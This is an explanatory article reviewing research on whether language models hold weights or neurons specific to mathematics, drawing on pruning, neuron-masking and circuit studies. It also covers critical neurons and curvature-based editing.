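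In Llama 3.2 1B, the GSM8K score after pruning fell as K rose to 5%, leveled off, and began to rise again after 10%. Raising K lengthens both the list of math weights and the list of exceptions, so more weights qualify for math but more of them are also excluded. At 100%, both lists would contain every weight and MathNeuro would select nothing.

#### Tests that played no part in the selection

RACE and MMLU are favorable tests for MathNeuro because the method uses them to decide which weights to spare. Christ and colleagues therefore tested the pruned models on eight other tasks. Three were mathematical: MATH, MathQA, and a set of grade-school problems called EGSM. The other five were HellaSwag, PIQA, WinoGrande, MuTual, and predicting the text of Wikipedia articles.

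Pruning these parameters removed most of the performance on the math tasks but left most of it on the others. We can't learn anything from MuTual here, because scores seemed to be at chance whichever weights the researchers pruned. The Wikipedia task measures how well a model predicts ordinary text, so it can reveal damage that a multiple-choice test would miss. MathQA is multiple-choice, so a drop there can't come from a model losing track halfway through a long written solution, although small models may score too close to chance to drop much.

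The researchers also repeated the whole procedure with MATH in place of GSM8K, using the same values of K, and got similar results. Even a single math problem and a single piece of other text were enough to find weights whose removal destroyed performance on GSM8K. The side effects were larger in that case, particularly on MMLU, because one passage of other text isn't enough to identify everything else the model needs its weights for.

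### How many weights, and where they are

With K at 15%, MathNeuro selected 1.51% of Llama 3.2 1B's weights when the other text was MMLU and 1.84% when it was RACE, or roughly 20 million weights. If the rankings for math and other text were unrelated, 85% of the top math weights would be missing from the other list, and MathNeuro would select nearly 13% of the weights it ranks. The actual figure is far lower because more than 80% of the top math weights are also top weights for other text. The model needs this much larger shared group as well as the selected weights to solve math problems, and deleting the shared group would damage its other abilities too.

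The even spread over the model's 16 layers partly results from how MathNeuro selects weights. It takes the same percentage of top weights from every layer, so it can't show whether one layer has ten times as many important weights as another. Only the share left after the subtraction can vary, and that share was similar throughout the model. A single layer could still matter much more than the others, which researchers can test by removing whole layers.

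MathNeuro also selects nearly the same weights each time. With 100 or more samples, the weights selected from two random draws of the same datasets overlapped by about 95%. Much of this stability comes from the formula. The model's weights are the same in every draw, and the size of each input is totaled over thousands of tokens, so it varies little. The overlap shows that the selection is reproducible, but pruning is needed to show that the selected weights matter.

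### How the damage grows with the number of weights

Shomali and colleagues report results for ten values of K instead of only the best one, which makes their 2026 replication the more informative study on this point. They used Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, and averaged over three runs. Here are the relative changes in English scores, with RACE as the other text:

| Top K% | Llama 1B: GSM8K | RACE | Qwen3 4B: GSM8K | RACE | Llama 8B: GSM8K | RACE |
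|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | −25.0% | −0.5% | +1.4% | −2.7% | −15.4% | −0.4% |
| 0.1% | −81.5% | −0.8% | −12.2% | −3.6% | −66.3% | −2.9% |
| 0.5% | −94.7% | −2.1% | −77.1% | −1.0% | −94.8% | −4.0% |
| 1% | −96.2% | −2.1% | −97.3% | −2.9% | −98.0% | −4.7% |
| 5% | −93.5% | −20.1% | −97.6% | −3.6% | −98.4% | −2.0% |
| 15% | −96.5% | −13.7% | −97.7% | −3.1% | −96.7% | −6.0% |

Pruning at a K of 1% reduced the share of GSM8K problems Llama 3.1 8B solved from 76.5% to about 1.5%, or three problems out of 200. Its RACE score fell only from 44.8% to 42.7%. In Llama 3.2 1B, pruning at a K of 0.1% removed four-fifths of the math score. MathNeuro can select at most one weight in a thousand at that setting, so pruning far fewer weights than the original study's figure of nearly 2% can remove most of a model's math score.

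Pruning Llama 3.2 1B also has much smaller side effects at a K of 1% than at the 15% Christ and colleagues chose for it. The model kept 94% of its chance-corrected RACE performance at 1%, but only 60% at 15%.

Pruning reduced general knowledge more than reading comprehension. With MMLU as the other text and a K of 1%, Qwen3 4B kept 90% of its chance-corrected MMLU score, Llama 3.1 8B kept 87%, and Llama 3.2 1B kept 73%. All three kept less than 8% of their GSM8K scores. Math suffered far more than general knowledge, but the smallest model's general knowledge can hardly be called intact when it lost about a quarter of it.

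Shomali and colleagues don't report results for pruning random weights from the whole model, so we can't use their tables to distinguish the side effects of pruning the selected weights from those of pruning as many at random. We have to rely on the original study for that comparison.

#### A few critical weights, or many?

Shomali and colleagues found that math scores fell steadily as they pruned larger random portions of a set of math-specific weights. Which of these weights they pruned hardly mattered, since three random draws for each portion size gave similar results. They concluded that the weights have a collective effect.

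This result rules out dependence on one or two critical weights. If the ability depended on a single weight, removing a random 50% of the set would destroy it in about half of the draws and leave it intact in the rest. The result is still consistent with the ability depending mostly on a few hundred weights, because a random half of the set would contain close to half of them every time, and the score would still fall steadily.

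The results for different values of K suggest that the top weights matter more than the rest. In Llama 3.1 8B, pruning the set for a K of 1% removed 98% of the math score, so pruning a random tenth of that set should remove about 10%. Pruning the set for a K of 0.1%, which starts from a tenth as many top-ranked weights, removed 66%. A larger share of those weights probably remains after the subtraction, so the smaller set may be somewhat more than a tenth the size of the larger one, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

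The importance of individual neurons is also hard to measure reliably. In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, Mishra (2026) found that the measured effects of single neurons were noise, and that effects were reproducible only for groups of about 100 neurons.

#### Removing whole neurons

Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, got a similar result with a simpler method. They used two Qwen2.5-Math models, which Alibaba had specialized for mathematics, and gave each MLP neuron a score:

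selectivity = (average activation on math − average activation on other text) / standard deviation

The math text came from GSM8K, and the other text came from question answering and everyday conversations. This score compares only activity and ignores the weights. Activity is also the part of MathNeuro's score that differs between the two kinds of text.

Removing the 10% of neurons with the highest selectivity destroyed the models' math performance. Removing the 10% with the lowest selectivity from the 7-billion-parameter model lowered its GSM8K score only from 94.5% to 92.2%. With the least selective 35% removed, it still solved 57.9% of the problems. The 1.5-billion-parameter model was less robust, and its score fell from 84.0% to 22.4%.

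The contrast at 10% is strong evidence that activity on math text helps identify the parameters a model needs for math. However, these cuts are much larger than MathNeuro's, and the models had extra math training, so we can't infer from the results how small the important group is in a general model.

### What the pruned models get wrong

In an example from Christ and colleagues, Betty is saving for a $100 wallet. She has half the money, her parents give her $15, and her grandparents give her twice as much as her parents. The intact Llama 3.2 1B correctly calculates that she needs another $5. After pruning, the model repeats that her grandparents gave her $15 until it reaches the length limit, without ever adding up the amounts.

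In Shomali and colleagues' examples, which used a K of 1% in the same model, the pruned model still attempts the calculation. In one problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The intact model answers $18. The pruned model writes that 4 − 3 is 2 and 16 − 3 is 8, then answers 8. In a French problem that calls for multiplication, it writes that 3 + 3 is 5.

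A Hindi example shows a different kind of error, a missing step rather than wrong arithmetic. A cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question asks for the distance between the stops. The pruned model correctly subtracts 20 from 60 but never subtracts the 15.

The researchers chose these few examples, so we can't use them to estimate how common each type of error is. The examples do suggest that pruning disturbs more than the addition circuits described in the previous section, because the pruned models fail at several parts of solving a problem.

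Repetition is also a common symptom of pruning, whether or not the pruned parameters are specific to math. When Siam and colleagues removed the 30% of neurons that were least selective for math from their larger model, 99.7% of its answers to GSM8K problems got stuck in a loop or failed to end properly. The model still solved 68.7% of the problems, because it often gave the correct answer before it started looping. The repetition in the wallet example is therefore not, by itself, evidence of damage to anything mathematical.

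The pruned models can still write. Christ and colleagues' pruned Llama 3.2 1B answered a medical question from MMLU and explained its choice in a fluent paragraph. This is only one example, but it is evidence against the idea that math scores fall simply because GSM8K requires long answers and pruned models can no longer write them.

### When pruning seemed to improve mathematics

Qwen3 4B didn't decline steadily like the two Llama models. The 19.3% rise in its strict GSM8K score, mentioned earlier, came at a K of 0.001%. The table below converts Shomali and colleagues' relative changes into approximate scores, again with RACE as the other text:

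| Top K% | GSM8K, strict | GSM8K, flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 73.5% | 81.5% |
| 0.0001% | 57.5% | 76.5% |
| 0.001% | 87.7% | 85.3% |
| 0.01% | 74.5% | 68.7% |
| 0.1% | 64.5% | 36.3% |
| 0.5% | 16.8% | 7.8% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 2.2% |

The worked examples in the prompt all close with the phrase that the strict rule requires ("The answer is"), but the intact Qwen model often doesn't follow their format. In a problem about a treasure chest, it writes four numbered steps with bold headings, correctly finds 595 gems, and ends with "Final Answer", so it gets no credit under the strict rule. After pruning, the model reaches the same answer in three short sentences and closes with the required phrase, so it gets credit.

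Long answers are also more likely to hit the length limit, which was 150 tokens for English, so shorter solutions can raise both scores even if the model's mathematics doesn't improve. The strict score rose by 14 points. The flexible score rose by 4 points, or about eight problems out of 200. The researchers found some corrected calculations among the new answers, but they attribute most of the gain to the format.

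The result with MMLU as the other text supports this. At the same K, the strict score rose by 8.8% and the flexible score fell by 13.3%. A real improvement in mathematics should have raised both.

A change in format can also hide damage. At a K of 0.1%, the model appears to keep most of its math ability under the strict rule but to lose more than half under the flexible one. The flexible score isn't necessarily more accurate, because the rule may be picking up stray numbers that the model writes after its answer. The two rules agree only at a K of 1%, where both scores are near 2%. Format can't explain that collapse, because the flexible rule should still have found many correct answers if pruning had only stopped the model from using the closing phrase.

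### Scaling the weights up

If the selected weights help with mathematics, making them slightly larger might improve a model's performance. Christ and colleagues multiplied them by 1.1 in the four smaller models and by 1.01 in Llama 3.1 8B. GSM8K scores rose by three to six percentage points (4–17% in relative terms), while RACE and MMLU scores barely changed. On MATH, factors of 1.01 to 1.05 gave relative gains of 5–35%.

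The evidence from scaling is much weaker than the evidence from pruning. A gain of three to six points on 200 problems is only six to twelve more correct answers, and the researchers chose whichever K and scaling factor worked best. Scaling random weights also helped in some models, though not consistently.

The gains in the replication were smaller. In Llama 3.2 1B, the largest relative gain in English was 9.7%, from 34.0% to about 37.3%. No value of K lowered the English score, but the gains did not grow steadily with the number of weights. For the two larger models, the changes ranged from −1.4% to +2.4%. Shomali and colleagues used a factor of only 1.01 for those models, which may have been too small to have much effect.

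They also compared answers before and after scaling, and concluded that scaling mostly corrects calculation errors and leaves the reasoning unchanged. In a problem about a bakery, the unmodified model correctly works out three costs of $204, $160 and $330 but adds them up to $734. With the selected weights scaled up, it gets the correct total of $694.

Two of the four examples fit this description less well. In a German problem, three friends guess how many jellybeans are in a jar, and the correct average is 80. The scaled model lists the guesses as 80, 100 and 120, whose average is 100, but still writes 80, which the scoring counts as correct. In a French problem, a man with $42 spends $7 on a ticket and $7 on popcorn at each visit to the cinema. The original model subtracts both from 42 and says that he can go 28 times. The scaled model changes the method rather than just correcting the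 calculation. It adds the two prices to get 14, then divides 42 by 14 to get the right answer of three.

### The same procedure in four languages

Shomali and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a model uses the same weights for mathematics in different languages. They machine-translated the tests from English into German, French and Hindi and checked about a tenth of the translations by hand. Then they selected and pruned weights separately for each language.

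The selective damage appeared in all four languages. In Llama 3.2 1B, with RACE as the other text and a K of 1%, the GSM8K score fell by 96% in English, 92% in German, 91% in French and 94% in Hindi. The RACE score fell by 1% to 6%. The intact model solved only 29 of the 200 Hindi problems (14.5%), and the pruned model solved one or two.

English had the most math-specific weights and Hindi the fewest, which roughly matches how well the models do in each language. Shomali and colleagues suggest the models have a more distributed and resilient mechanism for mathematics in English. The counts don't really support this, because MathNeuro starts from the same number of top weights in every language. A smaller set in Hindi means the lists for Hindi math and other Hindi text share more weights. This could happen if many of the most active inputs in Hindi deal with the script or the language itself,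 whatever the subject.

To compare the sets, the researchers divided the number of weights that two languages share by the number that appear in either set. If each top-K list were a random selection containing a fraction p of the weights, the expected overlap would be

p(1 − p) / (2 − p(1 − p))

or about 0.5% when p is 1%. The actual overlap was well above this for every pair of languages except in the first and last few layers, and it was highest in the middle of the model. German and French overlapped the most, and English and Hindi the least.

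Some of the differences between language pairs come from the overlap formula, which divides the number of shared weights by the number of distinct weights in the two sets. Two sets of 100 weights that share 50 have an overlap of 50/150, or 33%. If one of the sets has 200 weights and they still share 50, the overlap falls to 50/250, or 20%. The larger English sets therefore reduce English's overlap with every other language.

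The comparison with chance also overstates how much the languages share. MathNeuro uses the same |W| in every language, and weights of certain sizes are more likely to be selected. Two selections would therefore overlap more than random ones even if the languages activated unrelated inputs. A better baseline would account for the size of the weights. Sharing could be tested more directly by pruning the weights selected on German problems and measuring how much performance falls on English ones.

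## Are those parameters specific to mathematics?

A model's GSM8K score can collapse after pruning even if the pruned weights aren't specific to mathematics. GSM8K may just be the most demanding test, so any serious damage shows up there first.

Neuropsychologists have the same problem when they study brain injuries. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) cites a 2005 study of patients with severe agrammatic aphasia, who had lost much of their grammar but could still do arithmetic. On its own, this might only mean that arithmetic is easier than grammar. But if other patients lose arithmetic and keep their grammar, a difference in difficulty can't explain both cases. Researchers call this pair of findings a double dissociation.

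If a set of weights is specific to mathematics, removing it should harm performance on mathematics and do much less harm to other tasks that require the same kind of answer. Ideally, removing a different set should harm those other tasks much more than mathematics. Christ and colleagues clearly showed the harm to mathematics, but they have weaker evidence for the other conditions.

### What the control tasks can't rule out

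These are the tests that Christ and colleagues gave their pruned models:

| Test | Content | How the model answers |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, EGSM | Grade-school word problems | Writes a solution |
| MATH | Competition problems | Writes a solution |
| MathQA | Word problems | Chooses an option |
| RACE | Questions about a passage | Chooses an option |
| MMLU | Knowledge questions | Chooses an option |
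| HellaSwag | How a described scene continues | Chooses an option |
| PIQA | Practical physical tasks | Chooses an option |
| WinoGrande | What an ambiguous word refers to | Chooses an option |
| MuTual | The next reply in a conversation | Chooses an option (scores at chance) |
| WikiText | Wikipedia articles | Predicts each token of the existing text |

None of the tests outside mathematics requires the model to write anything. This matters because errors accumulate in long answers. Suppose pruning gives every token the model writes a 1% chance of starting a mistake it can't recover from. A 150-token solution then has a 22% chance of avoiding such a mistake, while a single choice between options has a 99% chance. The model would lose most of its GSM8K score and almost none of its RACE score, even though the damage wasn't specific to mathematics.

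WikiText comes closest to testing long text, but the model predicts each token from the real article's preceding text, so its own mistakes never accumulate. RACE and MMLU are fairer controls than they may seem, because each run used only one of them to decide which weights to spare.

The comparison with random pruning doesn't solve this problem. MathNeuro takes its weights from the top of the ranking, so they should matter more than random weights for any task the second list doesn't protect. RACE and MMLU protect the weights a model needs to read a question and recognize the answer, but they may not protect those it needs to write out a solution in steps.

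The loss is unlikely to be only a failure to write. The strongest evidence is that scores also fell sharply on MathQA, where the model only has to choose an option. The fluent medical answer described in the previous section also supports this, as do the pruned models' short, well-formed sentences with wrong sums in them. However, a single multiple-choice test is weak evidence, and these results don't show how much of the drop on GSM8K comes from mathematics and how much from writing.

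The most helpful controls would be code generation, which also requires long, exact answers, and written reasoning without numbers, such as working out who sits next to whom from a list of clues. If a pruned model could still do both, long answers would no longer be a plausible explanation. Nobody has reported the opposite experiment either, which would prune the weights that rank high on RACE but not on GSM8K and check whether the model can still do mathematics. Christ and colleagues leave applying their method to other abilities for future work.

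### Tests in which every task has the same form

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem of long answers by using 46 tasks that each require only a short continuation. It paired each problem with a near copy that has a different answer, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. Eight tasks tested language, 20 formal reasoning, nine physical intuition and nine social understanding. The study used six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They averaged between 81% and 85% in each domain, so differences in difficulty are unlikely to explain the results.

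For each task, the researchers scored every MLP neuron by

importance = (activation on the original − activation on the copy) × gradient

where the gradient is how fast the model's preference for the right answer changes as the neuron's activation changes. They took the top 0.1% of the neurons with positive scores, between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons per model. Then they gave the model a different task and replaced those neurons' activations with the ones from the near copy. The table shows the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points:

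| Neurons chosen for | Other tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical intuition | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social understanding | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Disturbing the neurons for formal reasoning does little harm to other abilities, and disturbing the neurons for language does almost no harm to reasoning. This is the closest result to a double dissociation in the literature on these models.

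However, "formal reasoning" covers more than mathematics. Nine of its tasks are arithmetic, four are logic, and seven involve code or simple algorithms such as sorting. Mathematics shared many more neurons with code than with physical intuition. The experiment separates formal reasoning from language, but not mathematics from code.

The method also exaggerates how much the model depends on these neurons, because activations from the near copy push it toward a specific wrong answer. Setting the activations to zero is closer to pruning. When the researchers did this in Qwen2.5 32B, formal reasoning dropped by 6.2 points instead of 32.9. Other domains lost only 0.7 points, so the damage was still selective.

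Larger sets of neurons were also less specific. In Qwen2.5 32B, averaged over the four domains, accuracy fell by 43.0 points within a domain and 16.6 points outside it with the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.1%. The most important neurons for a task are the most specialized, and a larger set includes many used in several domains.

#### The same numbers without a calculation

A neuron or connection might seem specific to arithmetic just because it responds to digits. Kisako and colleagues tested this in five models with up to eight billion parameters. They looked for circuits, meaning here the connections between attention heads and MLPs that matter most for a task. The tasks included calculating 2 * 1 + 3, calculating "two times one plus three", and writing out 2 * 1 + 3 in words without calculating it. There were also language tasks, such as choosing between "is" and "are".

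The researchers kept the top 2.5% of connections for one task, which formed its circuit, and replaced the signals in the rest with those from an altered version of the problem. They measured how much of the model's preference for the right answer remained, both on that task and on the others. The circuits for arithmetic in symbols and in words were similar and largely worked on each other's tasks. The circuit for writing out an expression was noticeably different, although it received the same symbols. Circuits for arithmetic and for language mostly failed on each other's tasks.

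They also compared two tasks that require working out a structure. In one, the model had to say which part of 6 + 2 * 5 to calculate first. In the other, it had to find the head word of the innermost phrase in a short sentence. The circuit for each task couldn't do the other task, so the models don't seem to use a shared mechanism for nested structure.

This is good evidence that the separation depends on the calculation and not only on the symbols, but weaker evidence that the mechanisms are fully independent. Most pairs of circuits had few connections in common, even when one could partly perform the other's task, and Kisako and colleagues suggest that a small number of shared connections may carry much of the signal. In Llama 3.1 8B, the circuit for writing out an expression could also calculate reasonably well. The researchers think it probably contained more connections than it needed,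 since this kind of overlap shrank when they used the smallest circuit that still did its own task.

### Neurons for code, but not for academic subjects

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, looked for neurons that belong to a single subject and found none. They used Qwen2.5 1.5B, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B, which have 939,008 MLP neurons between them. For each neuron, they averaged the size of its activation over text from four domains and calculated

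domain share = average activation in one domain / sum of the averages in all four

A neuron that is equally active in all four domains has a share of 25% in each. One with averages of 6, 2, 1 and 1 has a share of 60% in the first, which is the threshold the researchers used for a strong preference.

They did this with two sets of domains. The first was academic: quantitative subjects, biomedicine, humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. No neuron exceeded 60% in any of them, and 99% of the neurons were below 39%. A simple classifier could still identify the subject from the model's activations more than 85% of the time. It can do this by adding up small differences across many neurons, even if no single neuron is specific to one subject.

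In the second set of domains (English, code, Spanish and Chinese), between 0.65% and 1.14% of each model's neurons exceeded 60%. The researchers then masked the 2% of neurons that most strongly preferred one domain, setting their activations to zero, and compared the damage with that from masking as many random neurons. The model's error in predicting text from that domain rose by 1.82 to 3.37 nats on average, so the probability it gave the correct next token fell by a factor of about 6 to 29. The error in the other three domains hardly changed.

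When the researchers masked the top 2% for an academic subject, accuracy on that subject fell at most 2.4 times as much as accuracy on the others. The ratios for languages and code were far higher, between 37 and several hundred. The researchers describe the results for academic subjects as flat, which slightly understates the difference.

#### The link between code and mathematics

Armstrong and colleagues also gave the masked models 150 GSM8K problems:

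| Neurons masked | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 3B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | 37.3% | 40.7% |
| Random | 36.0% | 29.3% | 34.0% |
| English | 37.3% | 16.0% | 32.0% |
| Code | 18.7% | 5.3% | 18.0% |
| Spanish | 32.0% | 29.3% | 30.7% |
| Chinese | 34.7% | 19.3% | 34.7% |

In the three models, masking the neurons for code reduced the GSM8K score by 17, 24 and 16 points more than masking random neurons did. In all three, it also reduced the score more than masking the neurons for English did, even though GSM8K problems are in English. General damage to the models' English is unlikely to explain the drop, because masking the code neurons barely affected how well the models predicted English text.

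The other differences are harder to interpret. With 150 problems, each score has a margin of error of seven or eight points, and the researchers used only one random set of neurons per model. Qwen even scored five points higher with random neurons masked than with none masked.

In Llama, masking the Chinese neurons lowered the score by 10 points more than the random mask did. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the size of this effect reflects how much Chinese mathematics each model saw in training. That seems doubtful, because the effect was only 1.3 points in Qwen, which comes from a Chinese company and presumably saw the most.

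The code result matters for MathNeuro because RACE and MMLU contain very little code. A weight used for both mathematics and programming can rank high on GSM8K and low on RACE and MMLU, in which case MathNeuro will label it math-specific. "Specific to mathematics and code" would fit the pruning results equally well. Researchers could test this by using code as the comparison text or by measuring how well the pruned models can program.

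It isn't clear what the code neurons contribute to mathematics. They might track the values of variables, carry out exact steps in order, or just help the model read and write digits and operators. Armstrong and colleagues did not test the models on GSM8K with the neurons for quantitative subjects masked, so the experiment can't show whether those neurons matter as much.

#### Different tokens, different weights

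Armstrong and colleagues attribute their results to how models learn. After each batch of text, training mostly changes the weights that affected the predictions. Chinese and English use largely different tokens, so over billions of tokens, each can shape its own group of neurons without disturbing the other's. Questions about cellular respiration and differential equations are both written in academic English, so training on them changes many of the same weights, and neither subject develops its own neurons. On this account, separate groups of neurons form only where the training texts use largely different tokens.

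This is compatible with MathNeuro's results because MathNeuro selects single weights, and a weight can qualify even if its neuron has only a slight preference for mathematics. Suppose a neuron has a norm of 1.2 on math and 1.0 on other text, and a weight needs a score above 1.5 to get onto either list. Every weight between 1.25 and 1.5 leading out of that neuron then counts as math-specific. If the neuron's average activation is also 1.2 times as high on math as in each of the three other domains, its domain share for mathematics is only 29%.

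Averaging over all tokens can also hide a specialized neuron. A neuron might have an activation of 0.1 on ordinary tokens and 5 on the one token in a hundred where the model completes a sum. Its average would be 0.149 on mathematical text and 0.1 in each of the other three domains, for a share of 33%. That is far below the threshold, even though the neuron's main function is addition.

The academic test contained little that would activate such neurons anyway, because the researchers measured activations on the questions alone, without worked solutions. Solutions to GSM8K problems are full of digits, operators and equals signs, so their tokens may differ from those of ordinary English almost as much as code does. If so, the token-based account would predict some separate neurons for written calculation, even if there are none for mathematics as an academic subject.

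The claim that separation occurs only where the tokens differ is probably too strong. Han and colleagues found largely different neurons for physical intuition and social understanding, although both kinds of task are written in everyday English. Differences in vocabulary could explain part of this, but GPT-2, an old model that can't do the reasoning tasks, separated only language from everything else. Han and colleagues measured each neuron's effect on the answer at the last token of the prompt, which is a better way to find neurons that compute something than averaging their activity over a whole question.

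### Removing the most selective neurons from a math model

Siam and colleagues found that removing the 10% of neurons most selective for mathematics destroyed the Qwen2.5-Math models' performance on GSM8K. The pruned models' answers to questions about short passages and in everyday conversation stayed fairly close to the intact models'. Removing the least selective neurons changed these answers more than removing random neurons or the most selective ones did, but the larger model's GSM8K score barely fell when it lost 10% of its neurons this way.

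This resembles a double dissociation within a single model. It also partly addresses the objection about writing, because the models had to write replies in the conversations. But the researchers measured how close in meaning the pruned model's answers were to the intact model's, not whether they were correct. An answer can stay on topic and use much the same words while getting the key fact wrong, so this measure is much less strict than an exact match on GSM8K.

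Two models specialized for programming also collapsed when they lost their most selective neurons. Siam and colleagues deliberately excluded code from the comparison text for the math models, and math from that for the code models, because earlier research suggested that the two abilities share mechanisms. The math-selective neurons they found may therefore also be used for code, as may MathNeuro's weights.

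#### The random control and fine-tuning

Siam and colleagues compared removing the least selective neurons with removing two randomly drawn sets. The models always kept more of their performance in the first case, so a low selectivity score does identify neurons that matter less for the task.

They also fine-tuned the pruned models, meaning that they trained them further, on about 7,500 GSM8K problems. They used LoRA, a method that trains small additional tables of weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Here are the GSM8K scores:

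| Least selective neurons removed | 7B model: before | After fine-tuning | 1.5B model: before | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | – | 84.0% | – |
| 10% | 92.2% | 92.6% | 82.1% | 82.2% |
| 20% | 85.7% | 88.3% | 68.9% | 74.4% |
| 35% | 57.9% | 73.8% | 22.4% | 51.3% |

The heavily pruned models recovered substantially but not fully. They had kept the neurons that matter most for mathematics, so their recovery provides little evidence about those neurons. The researchers don't report fine-tuning a model that had lost its most selective neurons. Quick recovery in such a model would mean that other neurons could replace the lost ones, while recovery no faster than an untrained model learns would mean that the lost neurons had held most of its mathematical ability.

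### Neurons that every ability needs

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, found that masking between three and ten neurons in a model was enough to destroy all of its abilities. Three models with about 70 billion parameters scored exactly zero after masking on all seven benchmarks tested, including MATH, the programming test HumanEval and the factual test SimpleQA. Before masking, Llama 3.3 70B had scored 44% on MATH and 37% on SimpleQA.

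The masked models scored zero on GPQA Diamond, a science test with four options per question. Blind guessing would get about 25%, so they must have stopped giving usable answers.

In the 2025 preprint *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, researchers looked for these critical neurons in 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They added random noise to the numbers that represent the input tokens and ranked the neurons by the effects. Then they masked the top-ranked neurons one after another until the model's error in predicting text suddenly jumped. Masking only some of the critical neurons did little, but masking the full set caused a collapse. The preprint describes abrupt changes of this kind across all the abilities tested. Most of the critical neurons are in the W_down tables of the first and last layers.

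Qin and colleagues connect their finding with super weights, which are single weights whose removal cripples a model. Whether a weight is a super weight depends on how it combines with the unusually large activations that occur in some models, not simply on its size. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) reports that setting the largest weights to zero did no harm in Qwen2.5 1.5B or Gemma 2 9B. Qwen's largest weights are about 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo 1B, which does have super weights.

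A study has to rule out such units before it can claim selective damage to mathematics. Complete collapse is easy to notice, but a model with partial damage to a critical unit could still choose between options while failing to finish a long solution. In most of the tests above, this would look like damage to mathematics.

Comparison with random pruning is a poor safeguard against mistaking generally important parameters for math-specific ones. Suppose a model collapses only if it loses five particular neurons together. Removing a random 2% of its neurons would remove all five about three times in a billion. A selected set that happened to include them would do far more damage than a typical random set of the same size, for reasons that have nothing to do with mathematics.

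Armstrong and colleagues dealt with this by excluding the 0.1% of neurons with the highest average activity across all domains from both the selected and the random sets. MathNeuro has no such step, but subtracting the second list probably has most of the same effect, because it drops the weights that rank near the top on every kind of text. The WikiText results support this. When Christ and colleagues pruned the top math weights without the subtraction, the error in predicting Wikipedia articles rose so much that they left it off their charts. With the subtraction, the models could still predict the articles fairly well.

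The score that Siam and colleagues used also helps avoid mistaking critical neurons for math-specific ones, because a neuron that is equally active on math and other text scores near zero. Without their most selective neurons, the models still answered ordinary questions much as before, though they often wrote nonsense in response to math problems. If they had lost their critical neurons, they would probably have written nonsense in response to everything.

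## Why might arithmetic depend on weights that the rest of the model barely uses?

A model needs its critical neurons for everything it does, but arithmetic may also depend on parts of the model that matter a great deal for a few tokens and hardly at all for the rest. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, found evidence of this while trying to stop a model from reciting its training text. They removed the parts of three layers that mattered least on average. The model then recited far less and could still solve logic puzzles, but its GSM8K score fell by about a third.

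### Curvature

Training lowers a model's loss, which is its average error in predicting the next token. By the end of training the loss is near a low point, so a small move of the weights in any direction raises it only slowly at first. Curvature measures how quickly that rise speeds up. If a direction has curvature c, moving the weights a distance d along it raises the loss by about

½ · c · d²

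so a move twice as long costs four times as much. In the toy model whose output depends only on a − b, the direction that raises both weights together has a curvature of zero. The direction that raises one and lowers the other has a high curvature.

*CurvDelta* (2026) uses the same formula to limit the harm an edit can do. If no direction in the edit has a curvature above κ, the loss should rise by at most ½ · κ times the squared size of the edit. The formula is an approximation that works best for small changes, and deleting part of a weight table is not always small.

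The Hessian, a complete description of the curvature, has one entry for every pair of weights. The W_gate table in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B has about 59 million weights, so its part of the Hessian would have more than three quadrillion entries. A table that large is impractical to calculate and work with, so researchers use approximations.

#### K-FAC

Merullo and colleagues used an approximation from 2015 called K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). For each table of weights, it needs only two smaller tables:

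A = average of a aᵀ

G = average of g gᵀ

F ≈ G ⊗ A

Here a is the list of inputs to the weight table at one token, and g is the list of gradients at its outputs, meaning how fast the loss changes as each output changes. A records which inputs are active and which tend to be active together. G records which outputs affect the loss and which tend to affect it together. ⊗ means multiplying every entry of G by every entry of A. The result approximates F, the Fisher information matrix, which is used in place of the Hessian. For the W_gate table above, A and G together have about 222 million entries, a manageable number.

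Each of the two tables has its own set of independent directions, called eigenvectors. A has input patterns v_j with strengths μ_j, and G has output patterns u_i with strengths λ_i. Any pair of them defines a component u_i v_jᵀ, which reads one input pattern and writes one output pattern. Its curvature under K-FAC is simply λ_i μ_j. The weight table is the sum of all these components in different amounts:

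W = Σ C_ij u_i v_jᵀ, where C_ij = u_iᵀ W v_j

Every weight belongs to many components, so removing one component changes many weights slightly instead of deleting any of them.

#### The edit

Merullo and colleagues edited each table by keeping its highest-curvature components until these made up 60% of the total curvature, then setting the amounts C_ij of all the others to zero. For example, if λ is 3 or 1 and μ is 4 or 1, the four components have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1, which add up to 20. The first alone makes up 60% of the total, so the edit removes the other three. The edit can therefore remove most of a table's components while keeping most of its curvature.

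The ranking ignores C_ij, so the edit is not designed to minimize damage and can remove a component that makes up a large part of the table.

The researchers used OLMo-2 7B, whose public training data let them find passages that the model had memorized. They collected A and G from about 20 million tokens of training text, then edited W_gate and W_up in layers 23, 24 and 25 of 32. They chose these settings to suppress memorized text while preserving general performance. The procedure does not single out mathematics, unlike the pruning experiments with MathNeuro.

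### Why a rare direction looks unimportant

Just as averaging can hide a neuron that is active only on sums, it can hide a direction that a few tokens depend on completely. In this invented example, a general direction has a curvature of 5 on every token. An arithmetic direction has a curvature of 50 on the 1% of tokens where the model calculates something, and zero elsewhere. The edit removes a component of size 0.5, which costs ½ · c · 0.25:

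| | General direction | Arithmetic direction |
|---|---|---|
| Average curvature | 5 | 0.5 |
| Average cost of removal | 0.625 | 0.0625 |
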